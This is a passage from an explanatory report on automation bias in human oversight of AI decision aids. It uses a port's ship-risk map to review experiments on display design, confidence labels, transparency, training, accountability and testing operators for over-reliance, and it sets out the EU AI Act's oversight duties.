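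An agent's accuracy is also a poor guide to how many reviewers it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. The second system may have needed less review because it was better at signalling which of its answers were doubtful.

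No published experiment appears to have tested how well one person notices errors while supervising dozens of agents, let alone thousands, through a dashboard. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

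Fan-out gives a rough estimate of what such a dashboard would require. If each review took six minutes, one person could supervise 1,000 agents only if each agent worked acceptably for about 100 hours between reviews. Most deployed systems run for much less time without intervention. Pan and colleagues studied 86 of them and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

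## Measures against over-reliance and what each achieved

People sometimes follow a wrong warning even when they have enough time to check it. Researchers have tried to prevent these commission errors by changing what the display shows and when, how people train, and what they are accountable for. Most experiments studied these errors, and only a few measured whether people found dangers the system had not flagged.

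A measure can seem to work just because it makes people reject more advice, whether right or wrong. On the 1,000-vessel map with the strict threshold, about ten of the 17 red dots in a shift are harmless and seven are dangerous. If a new display led the officer to dismiss an extra tenth of the red dots at random, the port would avoid one wasted patrol per shift but miss 0.7 more dangerous vessels. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a wasted patrol, the display would do more harm than good. Experiments therefore need to measure how often people reject correct advice as well as wrong advice.

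### Showing a state without recommending an action

A display can show that a tanker's engines have failed and it is drifting, or it can show a recommended action, such as "send a tug". An officer who is shown the tanker's condition still has to work out a response, and may look at the evidence while doing so.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder compared a display that identified an icing problem with one that recommended what to do about it. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had the status display, which identified the problem, nine had the command display, which recommended a response, and nine had no aid.

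Accurate information helped pilots whether it came from a status display or a command display. Pilots stalled in 30% of cases with no aid and in about 89% with wrong information. Wrong commands were somewhat worse than wrong status information, and wrong information did more harm when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

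When either display was wrong, it did far more harm than choosing the other display could prevent. A likely reason is that a trained pilot who believes there is ice on the tail already knows how to respond, so the status display in effect tells the pilot what to do. The same would happen in a port where officers respond to every red dot by sending a boat. Leaving "send patrol" off the screen is more likely to help if officers can also call the ship or keep watching it.

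The advantage of status displays is also uncertain. Rovira and colleagues found a similar advantage when their aids were right 80% of the time, but McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, did not replicate it with pilots dealing with icing. A port risks little by showing only status, since accurate status information helped pilots too. But it should not expect this to prevent many commission errors, or to help when a dangerous ship's dot stays green.

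### Showing how confident the system is

McGuirl and Sarter mainly tested whether pilots would use an aid better if they could see its confidence level in each case. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw the aid's confidence level change as conditions changed.

Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls and estimated its accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. On a port map, that would mean recalling a boat as soon as the ship's behaviour stopped matching its risk flag.

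The aid's confidence level was an unusually informative signal for the pilots. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. If the ice is on either the wings or the tail, a pilot who does the opposite of every low-confidence recommendation will be right 75% of the time. Some pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, including the advice that was correct.

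The 2024 study tested a weaker signal on a map-based task. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could spot the vehicle, and allow for conditions such as rain along the route. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant 90% and 60%.

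When labels showed that the software was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice and took longer. These effects roughly cancelled out, so students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who didn't.

This is partly because someone who accepted all the advice would be right on 75% of missions, while someone who rejected everything labelled "somewhat confident" would be right on only 65%. The two labels appeared equally often, and even the weaker advice was usually correct. The label could therefore help only by showing people which advice to check more carefully. Students slowed down, but they did not become better at telling right advice from wrong.

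Changing the format of the number probably won't solve this. Bartlett and McCarley tried a numeric rating, a likelihood ratio and a percentage in a simpler task, and none improved how people used the aid. Graded alarms have done better in some experiments where people had a second task, and the 2024 study suggests that busy people may depend more on such information because they have less time to check. That would be a reason to show it to port officers, but nobody has tested this with the vehicle task.

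Showing confidence is most useful for dots near the threshold for action. If a port should send a boat whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5%, a red dot marked 40% and one marked 70% both justify a boat, and the numbers only show which to visit first. An amber dot marked 10% also justifies a boat but one marked 3% does not, so the operator needs the numbers to tell them apart.

A confidence display can also make some commission errors more likely. Students accepted more wrong advice when the software showed high confidence than when it showed moderate confidence, although this was reasonable given how rarely the high-confidence advice was wrong. A port has to check the map's percentages against past cases, because if they are too high, officers will be more likely to skip the checks that could expose the error.

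### Showing what the system took into account

Designers call a display "transparent" if it shows what a system considered and how it reached its advice. They hope that people who can see the reasoning will notice when it is wrong.

Each student in the 2024 study worked through 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. In the high-transparency missions, bar graphs showed which conditions the software had taken into account and how far it had adjusted its figures for each one. If the software had missed rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graphs, so a student could find the error by comparing the two.

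The graphs reduced under-reliance, as students accepted more correct advice. Students also decided faster and found the work less demanding. But they did not reject more wrong advice, even though they could see the evidence, so commission errors stayed about as common as before. Their overall ability to tell good advice from bad improved only because they accepted more of the good advice.

Transparency can even lead people to check less. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, let participants in a similar task verify the advice with a calculator, at a small financial cost. Participants with the more transparent aid used the calculator less and were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, because people saved effort without making worse decisions. That saving would be useful at a busy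 desk, but a port that hopes transparency will make its officers check more could find that they check less.

In the same experiment, raising the amount of money at stake prompted checks more effectively. Participants verified the advice more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, although they also reported a higher workload. A port could try marking the dots for vessels where a mistake would do the most harm, such as loaded tankers, so that officers know which flags deserve a full check.

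A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, described in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed, but also made people depend more on the automation. Most of the vehicle experiments used students. According to the 2024 study, experiments with experts in more realistic work, including ship navigation, have generally found that transparency improves performance.

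People may make better use of transparency when they have a reason to doubt the system. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff and colleagues, 2023), participants knew before each set of missions how reliable the software would be. More transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they knew the software was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. This is a problem for a port with an accurate map, because its officers will have little incentive to study the reasoning behind a flag that is almost always right.

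*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found in two experiments that letting people choose how much detail to see made them no more accurate than a fixed display did. Participants chose the more detailed display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when the stakes were higher. The first experiment had 73 students and 150 missions.

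The fixed detailed display did not improve accuracy in these two experiments either, although the researchers did find an improvement when they combined the results with those of their earlier studies. Designers should therefore be cautious about hiding important readings behind a "show details" button, since an officer may not press it when a mistake would be most serious.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, point out that researchers in these studies have usually combined the extra information with a recommendation, which may itself encourage automation bias. They suggest that people might do better with the information alone, which is the same idea as showing a state without a command.

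### Explanations that make checking easier

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of explaining the reasons for each of an AI's answers. Online participants judged the tone of product reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, helped by an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

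Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce over-reliance under some conditions. In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze, with a simulated AI suggesting one. Highlighting the AI's route let them check its answer by following a line instead of solving the maze. This reduced over-reliance in difficult mazes but made little difference in easy ones, where the answer was already easy to check. Explanations that took more effort to use were less helpful, and paying people more for correct answers also affected over-reliance.

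These results make sense together if people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from it. A paragraph arguing that a review is positive makes the answer sound more convincing, but the reader still has to read the review to judge it. A highlighted route is easier to check because a wrong one visibly goes through a wall.

The ship whose position jumped 74 km shows how this applies to a map. The label "Extreme anomaly: position jump" explains the flag but does not help the officer check it. "74 km in 1 hour 54 minutes; at its declared speed the ship would cover 71 km" gives the officer the reason for the flag and the reason to doubt it. Given Beck and colleagues' results, a port should also make flags at least as easy to dismiss as to confirm.

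Some flags have no explanation that is easy to check. If an explanation is based on a ship's AIS broadcast, the officer can't tell from it that the broadcast is false, however clear it is. Explanations also appear only with flags, so they don't help the officer find a dangerous ship that the map shows as green.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

People may also accept wrong advice because they see it before they have thought about the case. "Cognitive forcing", a term borrowed from medicine, means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before they act.

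Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was sometimes wrong. In one version of the task, participants had to make their own choice before they saw the suggestion. In the other two, they had to wait for it or press a button to ask for it. People relied less on wrong suggestions in these versions than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared straight away.

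Participants disliked the extra effort and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The measure was also more helpful to people who enjoy demanding mental work than to those who don't, so it may be least helpful to the officers most prone to over-reliance.

A later study with professionals suggests that deciding first can also make people reject good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with them, whether or not the findings were correct. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task.

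This is, or is close to, the problem described earlier of rejecting advice at random. People who have committed to an answer may defend it. The measure is therefore safest when the person's own judgement is nearly as good as the system's, as it may be for an experienced port officer with access to the raw data.

On a map, the officer sees the colour before making any decision. A port could hide the risk score and the reason for the flag until the officer has looked at the track and recorded an initial judgement. Even if this added only a minute per dot, doing it for all 58 flagged dots would raise the officer's checking time from 73% to 85% of the shift and increase the average wait before a check from about eight minutes to 19. If the port required this step only for red dots, the average wait would be about ten minutes. Urgent collision warnings should skip it.

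Requiring careful judgement on everything may also wear people out. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with four groups of three people, who had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops did not measure over-reliance, but they give a reason to choose carefully which dots the officer has to judge first.

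Deciding first could also reduce omission errors if the map occasionally showed a few green dots in grey for the officer to assess. The officer would then have to look at vessels the system has marked as safe. None of the experiments described here tested this.

### Training people on the system's failures

Telling people that a system can fail may have less effect than letting them see it fail. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey compared the two approaches in 2008, with 24 participants and a life-support simulation like the one Manzey later used. During training, the automated aid gave half of the participants some wrong diagnoses. The others were only told that it could make mistakes.

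Participants who had experienced failures during training checked significantly more of the readings they needed before accepting later diagnoses, but still not all of them. About a fifth of the 24 participants followed a wrong diagnosis during the test, and these participants had checked particularly little. Too few people made this commission error to show whether the training prevented it as well as increasing checks.

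In Manzey's later experiment, fewer students accepted the final wrong diagnosis if they had seen the aid fail early on. This is better evidence on the errors themselves. If the early failure had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 20, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance.

Teaching people about automation bias has had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in an experiment that teaching students about the bias and the errors it causes reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. In a 2001 simulator study with professional aircrews, Mosier and colleagues found that such training had no effect. On-screen prompts to verify automated information did not help either.

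A port should probably train officers on dangers the map fails to flag as well as on false alarms, because learning to doubt red dots does not necessarily teach them to check green ones.

Training takes officers' time and can make them trust the system less than it deserves. These studies do not show whether officers would keep checking more carefully through months in which the map made almost no mistakes, so a port would probably need to repeat the training.

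### Making people answer for their decisions

Accountability is one of the few measures shown to reduce both kinds of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested 181 students on their joystick-and-gauges task. Some students expected to have to justify their performance afterwards, and the researchers varied which aspect of it they would have to justify.

Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors, but those held accountable for how well they used the joystick or how quickly they responded did not. The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so this result is stronger evidence than the finding that pilots who felt accountable checked more. However, the participants were students in a short session, with gauges that made the truth easy to see.

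A port that judges officers by how quickly they clear red dots can make over-reliance worse, because it rewards them for skipping checks.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in their 1999 review of research on accountability that people think most self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain to a well-informed audience, whose view they don't know, how they reached a decision. An officer who knows the supervisor trusts the map can satisfy the supervisor by agreeing with it. The review suggests that a supervisor could do better by picking a few decisions each week, including some where the officer left a dot green, and asking which readings the officer used and why they were enough.

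This takes up the supervisor's time and may lengthen the officer's checks. It also requires a display that gives officers something to check, because it would be unfair to hold them responsible for errors they had no way to find.

### Adding a second operator

In theory, adding a second person should reduce missed events. In Skitka's earlier experiment, students with an aid failed to respond to 41% of the events it did not announce. If two people with that miss rate worked independently, both would miss the same event only about 17% of the time.

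Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found no such improvement when they compared two-person student crews with students working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. In a 2001 study, Mosier and colleagues found that automation bias also persisted in professional aircrews. Some crews shared the false memories of an engine fire that individual pilots had reported.

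The calculation fails because two people at the same display do not make independent errors. A green dot gives both the same reason not to look. Each may also make less effort because the other is there, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

A second officer is more likely to catch errors when working from different information than the first. One officer could check flagged dots on the usual risk-coloured map while the other watches radar tracks without risk colours, and each could record a view before they discuss a ship. None of the studies described here tested this arrangement on a risk map, and it roughly doubles the staff needed for those ships. A second officer on the same display still shortens the queue of unchecked flags, so the post may be worth funding even if it does little to correct automation bias.

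### Following the operator's eyes

A system can track where the operator is looking and point out only the changes the operator seems to have missed, rather than making every change conspicuous. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested such an aid with 25 students, most of them in military training programmes.

Each student commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy, using a large map that showed the convoy, known threats and the areas three drones had scanned. When something important happened, such as the loss of a drone, the system showed a message, a colour change or a blinking box only if the student did not look at the relevant part of the display within three seconds. Every student completed one session with these cues and one without. In each session, the researchers twice took the student away from the map to do another task.

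Students scored higher with the aid on average, but the difference appeared only among those who used it in their second session. Those who used it first scored about the same in both sessions. Practice could explain this pattern. If the aid and one session of practice each add the same number of points, students who get the aid second gain from both, while for those who get it first, practice makes up for losing the aid. The experiment therefore can't show whether the aid helps everyone or only people who already know the task.

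The score combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the number of late strikes the student reported, so it does not measure how many changes people missed. The aid did not significantly shorten the time people took to make a first decision after an interruption, when a list of missed changes should be especially useful.

Afterwards, 88% of the students said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues see this as a sign that the aid was unobtrusive, and suggest that information can influence people without their knowing. A simpler explanation is that students read the messages but didn't realise they depended on where the students were looking. Several described acting on a message that a drone had been destroyed.

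The researchers had to calibrate the eye tracker before each session, and they lost data from two students because calibration failed. The tracker's stated accuracy of 0.3 degrees is about 4 mm on a screen 70 cm away, so it might not show which ship someone is looking at in a busy anchorage. It also can't show whether they understood what they looked at.

The aid pointed only to events the software had detected, so it would not reveal a drifting tanker whose dot was wrongly green. A port could use the same eye-tracking equipment to mark green dots that the officer has not looked at for an hour. That would address omission errors more directly, but the experiment did not test it. Dimming harmless dots and listing changes beside the map both have stronger experimental support, and neither needs an eye tracker.

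### Matching the measure to the error

| Measure | Omission errors | Commission errors | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State without a command** | No reason to expect a change | Perhaps slightly fewer | Weak: experiments disagree |
| **Confidence for each case** | Not tested for unflagged dangers | Fewer if low confidence usually means the advice is wrong; otherwise people also reject more correct advice | Mixed: it helped pilots but not students |
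| **Transparency** | Not tested for unflagged dangers | Usually little change, though people accept more correct advice | Good for speed and overall accuracy, weak for commission errors |
| **Explanations** | No reason to expect a change | Fewer if they make checking easy, otherwise sometimes more | Moderate, but from tasks unlike a map |
| **Deciding first** | Could help if it included green dots, but untested | Fewer, with a risk of rejecting correct advice | Moderate: an online experiment and a small study of professionals |
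| **Training with failures** | Might help if it included missed dangers | More checking and probably fewer errors | Moderate: small laboratory experiments |
| **Accountability for accuracy** | Fewer | Fewer | Moderate: one randomised experiment with students |
| **Second operator at the same display** | No improvement found | No improvement found | Moderate: studies of students and aircrews agree |
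| **Eye-tracking aid** | May help with changes the software detects, but not with dangers it misses | Not tested | Weak: one small experiment with a possible practice effect |

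## Testing whether operators over-rely on the map

Most of the evidence for these measures comes from students, pilots and doctors doing other tasks, so a port that adopts one still has to find out whether its own officers over-rely on the map. The basic test is to show officers some cases that the map gets wrong, then compare their errors with those of officers who see the same cases without risk colours. Small choices in the test's design can change the result, and sometimes reverse it.

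### Choosing cases with a known answer

An evaluator must decide the right response to each case before anyone takes the test. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to accept whatever the officers did as reasonable. Recorded traffic is a good source of cases because the port already knows which ships ran aground and which searches found drugs. For recordings without a known outcome, two or three experienced officers can each judge the traffic separately, with no colours and no time limit. The evaluator can then drop the cases on which they disagree.

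The evaluator should record both what the ship was doing and which response the available readings justified, because sending a boat on good evidence is not an error even if the ship proves harmless.

Some tasks have no agreed right answer. If police visit a tagged man because his dot turned red, and he commits no offence that night, nobody can know what he would have done without the visit. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a similar problem in hiring. The maker of a hiring tool might treat its choices as unfair when one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest group's. If the tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below that threshold, but a human overseer might see nothing unfair in a difference of one candidate. An evaluator who counted the overseer's judgement as automation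 bias would be measuring a disagreement about fairness.

Even a numerical answer can be scored in more than one way, so an evaluator who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results can pick the more convenient verdict. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI reduced the average error in people's estimates of tumour cells. The results look worse if we count only whether each estimate fell on the correct side of the 25% cut-off. In 67 of 560 assessments, people moved their estimate across the cut-off to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 38 made a right answer wrong and 29 made a wrong answer right, a difference that could be due to chance.

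### Planting errors and recording what officers do

The test needs both misses and false alarms. To create a miss, the evaluator can replay a recording of the drifting tanker and keep its dot green. To create a false alarm, the evaluator turns a harmless ship's dot red and makes sure its data box contains a reading that contradicts the flag.

Errors invented for a test may differ from the ones a map really makes. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by using the real errors of a working AI system. A port can similarly use its map's past errors, but only those that somebody discovered.

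The comparison group should have the same map, raw data and time limit, but no risk colours. Both groups should also answer the radio and write the log, because people who have only one thing to watch catch nearly every failure. The evaluator should assign officers to the groups at random, so that the more careful ones do not all end up in the same group.

If a test includes many cases, the same officers can work both with and without colours. This design needs fewer people and stops differences between individuals from distorting the comparison. Rosbach and colleagues used it, but all their participants worked unaided first, so practice may explain some of the later improvement. Testing whether officers notice a rare danger that the map has been set up to miss, such as a drifting tanker, needs two separate groups, because an officer who has found the tanker once will look for it the next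 time.

The software should log when each dot changed colour, which readings the officer opened and when, and when the officer decided. It needs the time each reading was opened because an officer may open the readings only after sending the boat, to fill in the report. If the log has no readings opened before the decision, the officer skipped the check.

When an officer fails to correct a planted error, the evaluator should look for other causes before blaming the colours. Faas and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others, describe four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job well. More training about automation bias would not help an officer who recognised a wrong flag but lacked the means to cancel the patrol, or one who was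 too tired after a double shift to stay in control.

### What to calculate

Operators' overall error rate hides over-reliance because most of the map's output is correct. The evaluator has to calculate their error rate separately for the cases the map gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| **Over-reliance** | Error rate with colours − error rate without colours, both on cases the map gets wrong |
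| **Reversal rate** | Correct first judgements that officers abandon after wrong output ÷ all correct first judgements on cases with wrong output |
| **Under-reliance** | Correct outputs that officers reject ÷ all correct outputs |
| **Gain from working together** | Accuracy of officers with the map − accuracy of officers alone or the map alone, whichever is higher |

The reversal rate depends heavily on which judgements are counted in the denominator. Suppose 30 officers each judge 20 ships without colours, then see the colours and may change their answers. The map is wrong about two of the ships, so 60 judgements involve a wrong colour. The officers were right at first in 48 of these and reversed 12 of those correct answers, a rate of 25%. Dividing the same 12 reversals by all 600 judgements gives 2%, which makes the problem look small. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues report is a share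 of all assessments with AI, so it is not comparable with the 25%.

Some officers would also change their minds without seeing any colours. A second group should therefore judge the ships twice unaided. If that group reversed three of 48 correct judgements, or about 6%, the colours would account for roughly 19 of the 25 percentage points.

The reversal rate works better for false alarms than for misses. On a normal shift, an officer forms no first judgement about most green dots. Asking for one would draw the officer's attention to the ship, so the test could no longer measure whether they would have noticed it unprompted.

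If officers give their answers as numbers, the evaluator can also measure how far they move towards the map's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (map's estimate − first estimate)

An officer who first puts the chance of danger at 20%, sees 60% on the map and settles on 40% has moved 20 of the 40 points towards the map's estimate, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the map, and 1 means the officer fully adopted its estimate. The weight is negative if the officer moves away from the map's estimate, and undefined if the first estimate already equals it.

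Rosbach and colleagues used a version that divides the size of the officer's change by the sum of that change and the distance still left to the advice, so the result always falls between 0 and 1. But this version ignores direction. If the officer in the example distrusted the map and dropped from 20% to 0%, the original formula would give −0.5. The adjusted one would give 20/(20 + 60), or 0.25, which looks like following a quarter of the advice. Their main finding doesn't depend on this flaw, because they also ran a regression that keeps the direction. It gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the person's own first estimate a weight of 0.55.

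A weight near one half doesn't by itself show over-reliance. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway toward the advice is generally rational when it is independent of one's own estimate, although people typically move only about 30% of the way. If the map is much more accurate than the officer, the best weight is higher.

### Thirty operators and one drifting tanker

Suppose testers deliberately leave a dangerous tanker's dot green, and 12 of 30 officers using the risk-coloured map overlook the tanker. Another 30 officers see the same traffic without colours, and three overlook it.

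| | Overlooked the tanker | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With colours** | 12 of 30 | 40% | about 25% to 58% |
| **Without colours** | 3 of 30 | 10% | about 3% to 26% |

The estimate of over-reliance is the difference, 30 percentage points, because the 40% includes officers who would have missed the tanker even without the colours. The 95% interval for the difference is about 8 to 49 points, so the colours probably made officers worse at finding this tanker, but the effect could be modest or very large. The test doesn't show that the 12 officers were careless, because nobody watching 942 green dots can open them all.

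A smaller port will get a less precise estimate. If it tests 12 officers with the colours shown and five overlook the tanker, the confidence interval for their miss rate runs from about 19% to 68%. Ports that use the same map could combine their officers in one larger test to narrow the interval.

The result also applies to only one kind of miss. Officers might respond differently to two ships whose identities have swapped. A better test would randomly assign each officer one of several kinds of miss.

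To see whether the map is worth having, the evaluator also needs results for the dangerous vessels that the map flags. Suppose the map flags nine in ten dangerous vessels. Suppose also that officers without colours find 75% of these flagged vessels, while officers with colours act on 95% of them.

| | Vessels the map flags | Vessels the map misses | All dangerous vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map alone** | 100% | 0% | 90% |
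| **Officers alone** | 75% | 90% | 76.5% |
| **Officers with the map** | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |

Officers with the map find far fewer of the dangerous vessels it misses than officers alone do, but they find more dangerous vessels overall. Under-reliance on correct flags is 5%. Their detection rate is only 1.5 points higher than that of the map alone, but following the map alone at the lenient threshold would send about 50 boats to harmless ships every shift. The evaluator should also count wasted patrols, since sending a boat to every ship would find all the dangerous ones.

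The last column weights the results by how often the map is right about a dangerous vessel. An evaluator who planted equal numbers of hits and misses and took a simple average would get 77.5% with the map and 82.5% without it. The map would seem harmful only because the test contained five times as many misses as real traffic.

### Why thirty errors for one operator is not the same test

It is cheaper to plant 30 misses in front of one officer than to recruit 30 officers. But even if the officer catches all 30, the result only limits how high the miss rate could plausibly be. An officer who misses a fraction p of such errors will catch all 30 with probability

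(1 − p)³⁰

This falls to 5% when p is 9.5%. An officer with a perfect score could therefore still miss almost one error in ten. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of planted errors, so showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 planted errors with no misses. The limit would also apply only to that officer, not to colleagues.

Planting many errors also changes how the officer behaves. The 1,000-vessel map leaves about one dangerous vessel green per shift, so 30 misses in one session would equal 30 shifts of misses. After the first few, most officers would start opening green dots to find the next one. Because experiencing failures trains the officer, only the first planted error shows how an officer responds after a long run of correct output. The other 29 mainly show how well the officer can search when expecting trouble.

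A port can instead plant errors rarely and spread them over ordinary shifts. Airport X-ray machines already insert fictitious weapons into images of real bags and notify the screener afterwards. On a live map, the software would have to reveal the test before a boat left in response, and plant no errors during an emergency. Officers should know that such tests happen but not when. Knowing this may make them check more, which is a problem for a single evaluation but a benefit if the port tests permanently.

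### Signs that are easy to misread

Ports without test results often judge reliance from data the system already records. The least informative of these data is a high rate of agreement between officers and the map. With the lenient threshold, an officer who copied every colour would always agree with the map and would classify 95% of vessels correctly. High agreement can show that officers rarely reject correct output, but to find out whether they are checking it, the evaluator has to measure how often they agree when the map is wrong.

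A sudden drop in trust may be the first sign of a badly tuned rule, but trust questionnaires don't show how officers use the map. In Manzey's life-support experiment, students' trust fell after an error and then recovered, but their checking hardly changed. Confidence is also a poor sign of accuracy. Rosbach and colleagues found that average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when people had AI support, although the AI was substantially wrong on about half the images. People also relied on the AI more when they were more confident in their aided answers.

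Eye tracking is more useful for showing that an officer skipped a check than for showing that the officer made one. If an officer's eyes never went near the tanker, the officer can't have compared its course with the shoreline. Looking at the tanker is much weaker evidence of a check, because people can look straight at a reading and fail to take it in. The evaluator can ask what the reading showed, as Manzey's team did, but only after the decision, because asking earlier would hint that the reading matters.

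Few overrides may be a good or a bad sign, depending on how often the map is wrong. A careful officer would hardly ever override a collision warning that is right 99 times in 100. But with the strict threshold, about ten of the 17 red dots in a shift mark harmless ships. If an officer dismisses one and sends boats to the other 16, at least nine boats go to harmless ships. The officer may have skipped the checks, or may have checked and found nothing that made the danger small enough to ignore. The log of opened readings can help show which happened. Frequent overrides don't prove vigilance, because an officer can reject flags at random.

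### What the EU's AI Act requires

In the European Union, testing for over-reliance may become part of complying with the law. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the AI Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. *Article 14*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's site, requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market ("providers") to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable those people to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also enable them to remember that they may follow the output automatically or trust it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

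The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a risk map, the provider would usually be the software company and the deployer would be the port or monitoring centre.

Not every live risk map counts as high-risk. A map that scores how likely tagged offenders are to reoffend probably does, because Annex III of the Act lists systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess that risk, and the Act's definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties. It is less clear whether a map of ship traffic counts. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page mentions safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not shipping, so a port's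 map might fall outside Article 14 unless another part of the Act covers it.

The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover naval air defence. Separate laws for the aircraft and machinery industries largely govern the AI inside their products. The EU also amended those laws in 2026, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two new dates:

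| Type of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| **Uses listed in Annex III**, such as law enforcement, employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| **AI built into regulated products** under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The Annex III duties were originally due on 2 August 2026, so providers of those systems have gained 16 months. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the 2028 date applies to products in Section A of Annex I. Products in Section B are governed mainly by the laws for their own industries.

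Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd from camera images. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because two-person crews at the same display made as many errors as individuals in experiments by Skitka and Mosier's team. However, EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of this technology.

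A provider may also avoid the high-risk category by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers make this judgement themselves, and that a system meant only to support a decision can end up determining it if people over-rely on it. The European Commission explains that a police tool that assesses the danger to victims of domestic violence can't use this exemption because it involves profiling. By the same reasoning, a map that profiles tagged offenders could not use it either.

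### Whether the law can demand awareness, and whether anyone can prove it

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers should take measures that make automation bias less likely. They expect some providers to read the awareness duty more narrowly, as requiring only that they warn operators about the bias, whether or not operators take the warning in. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The experiments on training give their view some support, since simply teaching people about automation bias had mixed results.

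The provider also can't control many of the causes of automation bias. It designs the display and writes the instructions, while the deployer decides how many dots an officer watches, how long the shift lasts and whom the officer answers to. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is plausible to read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty for the causes they control, but that duty isn't explicit in the text.

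Proving a breach would be harder still. Courts can establish inner states, such as a defendant's intent, but they can rarely tell from a single decision that automation bias caused it. In the tanker test, twelve officers with colours overlooked the tanker. The unaided group's results suggest that about three of them would have overlooked it anyway, but nobody can tell which three. The test is therefore good evidence that the colours affected the group, but it can't prove that they misled a particular officer.

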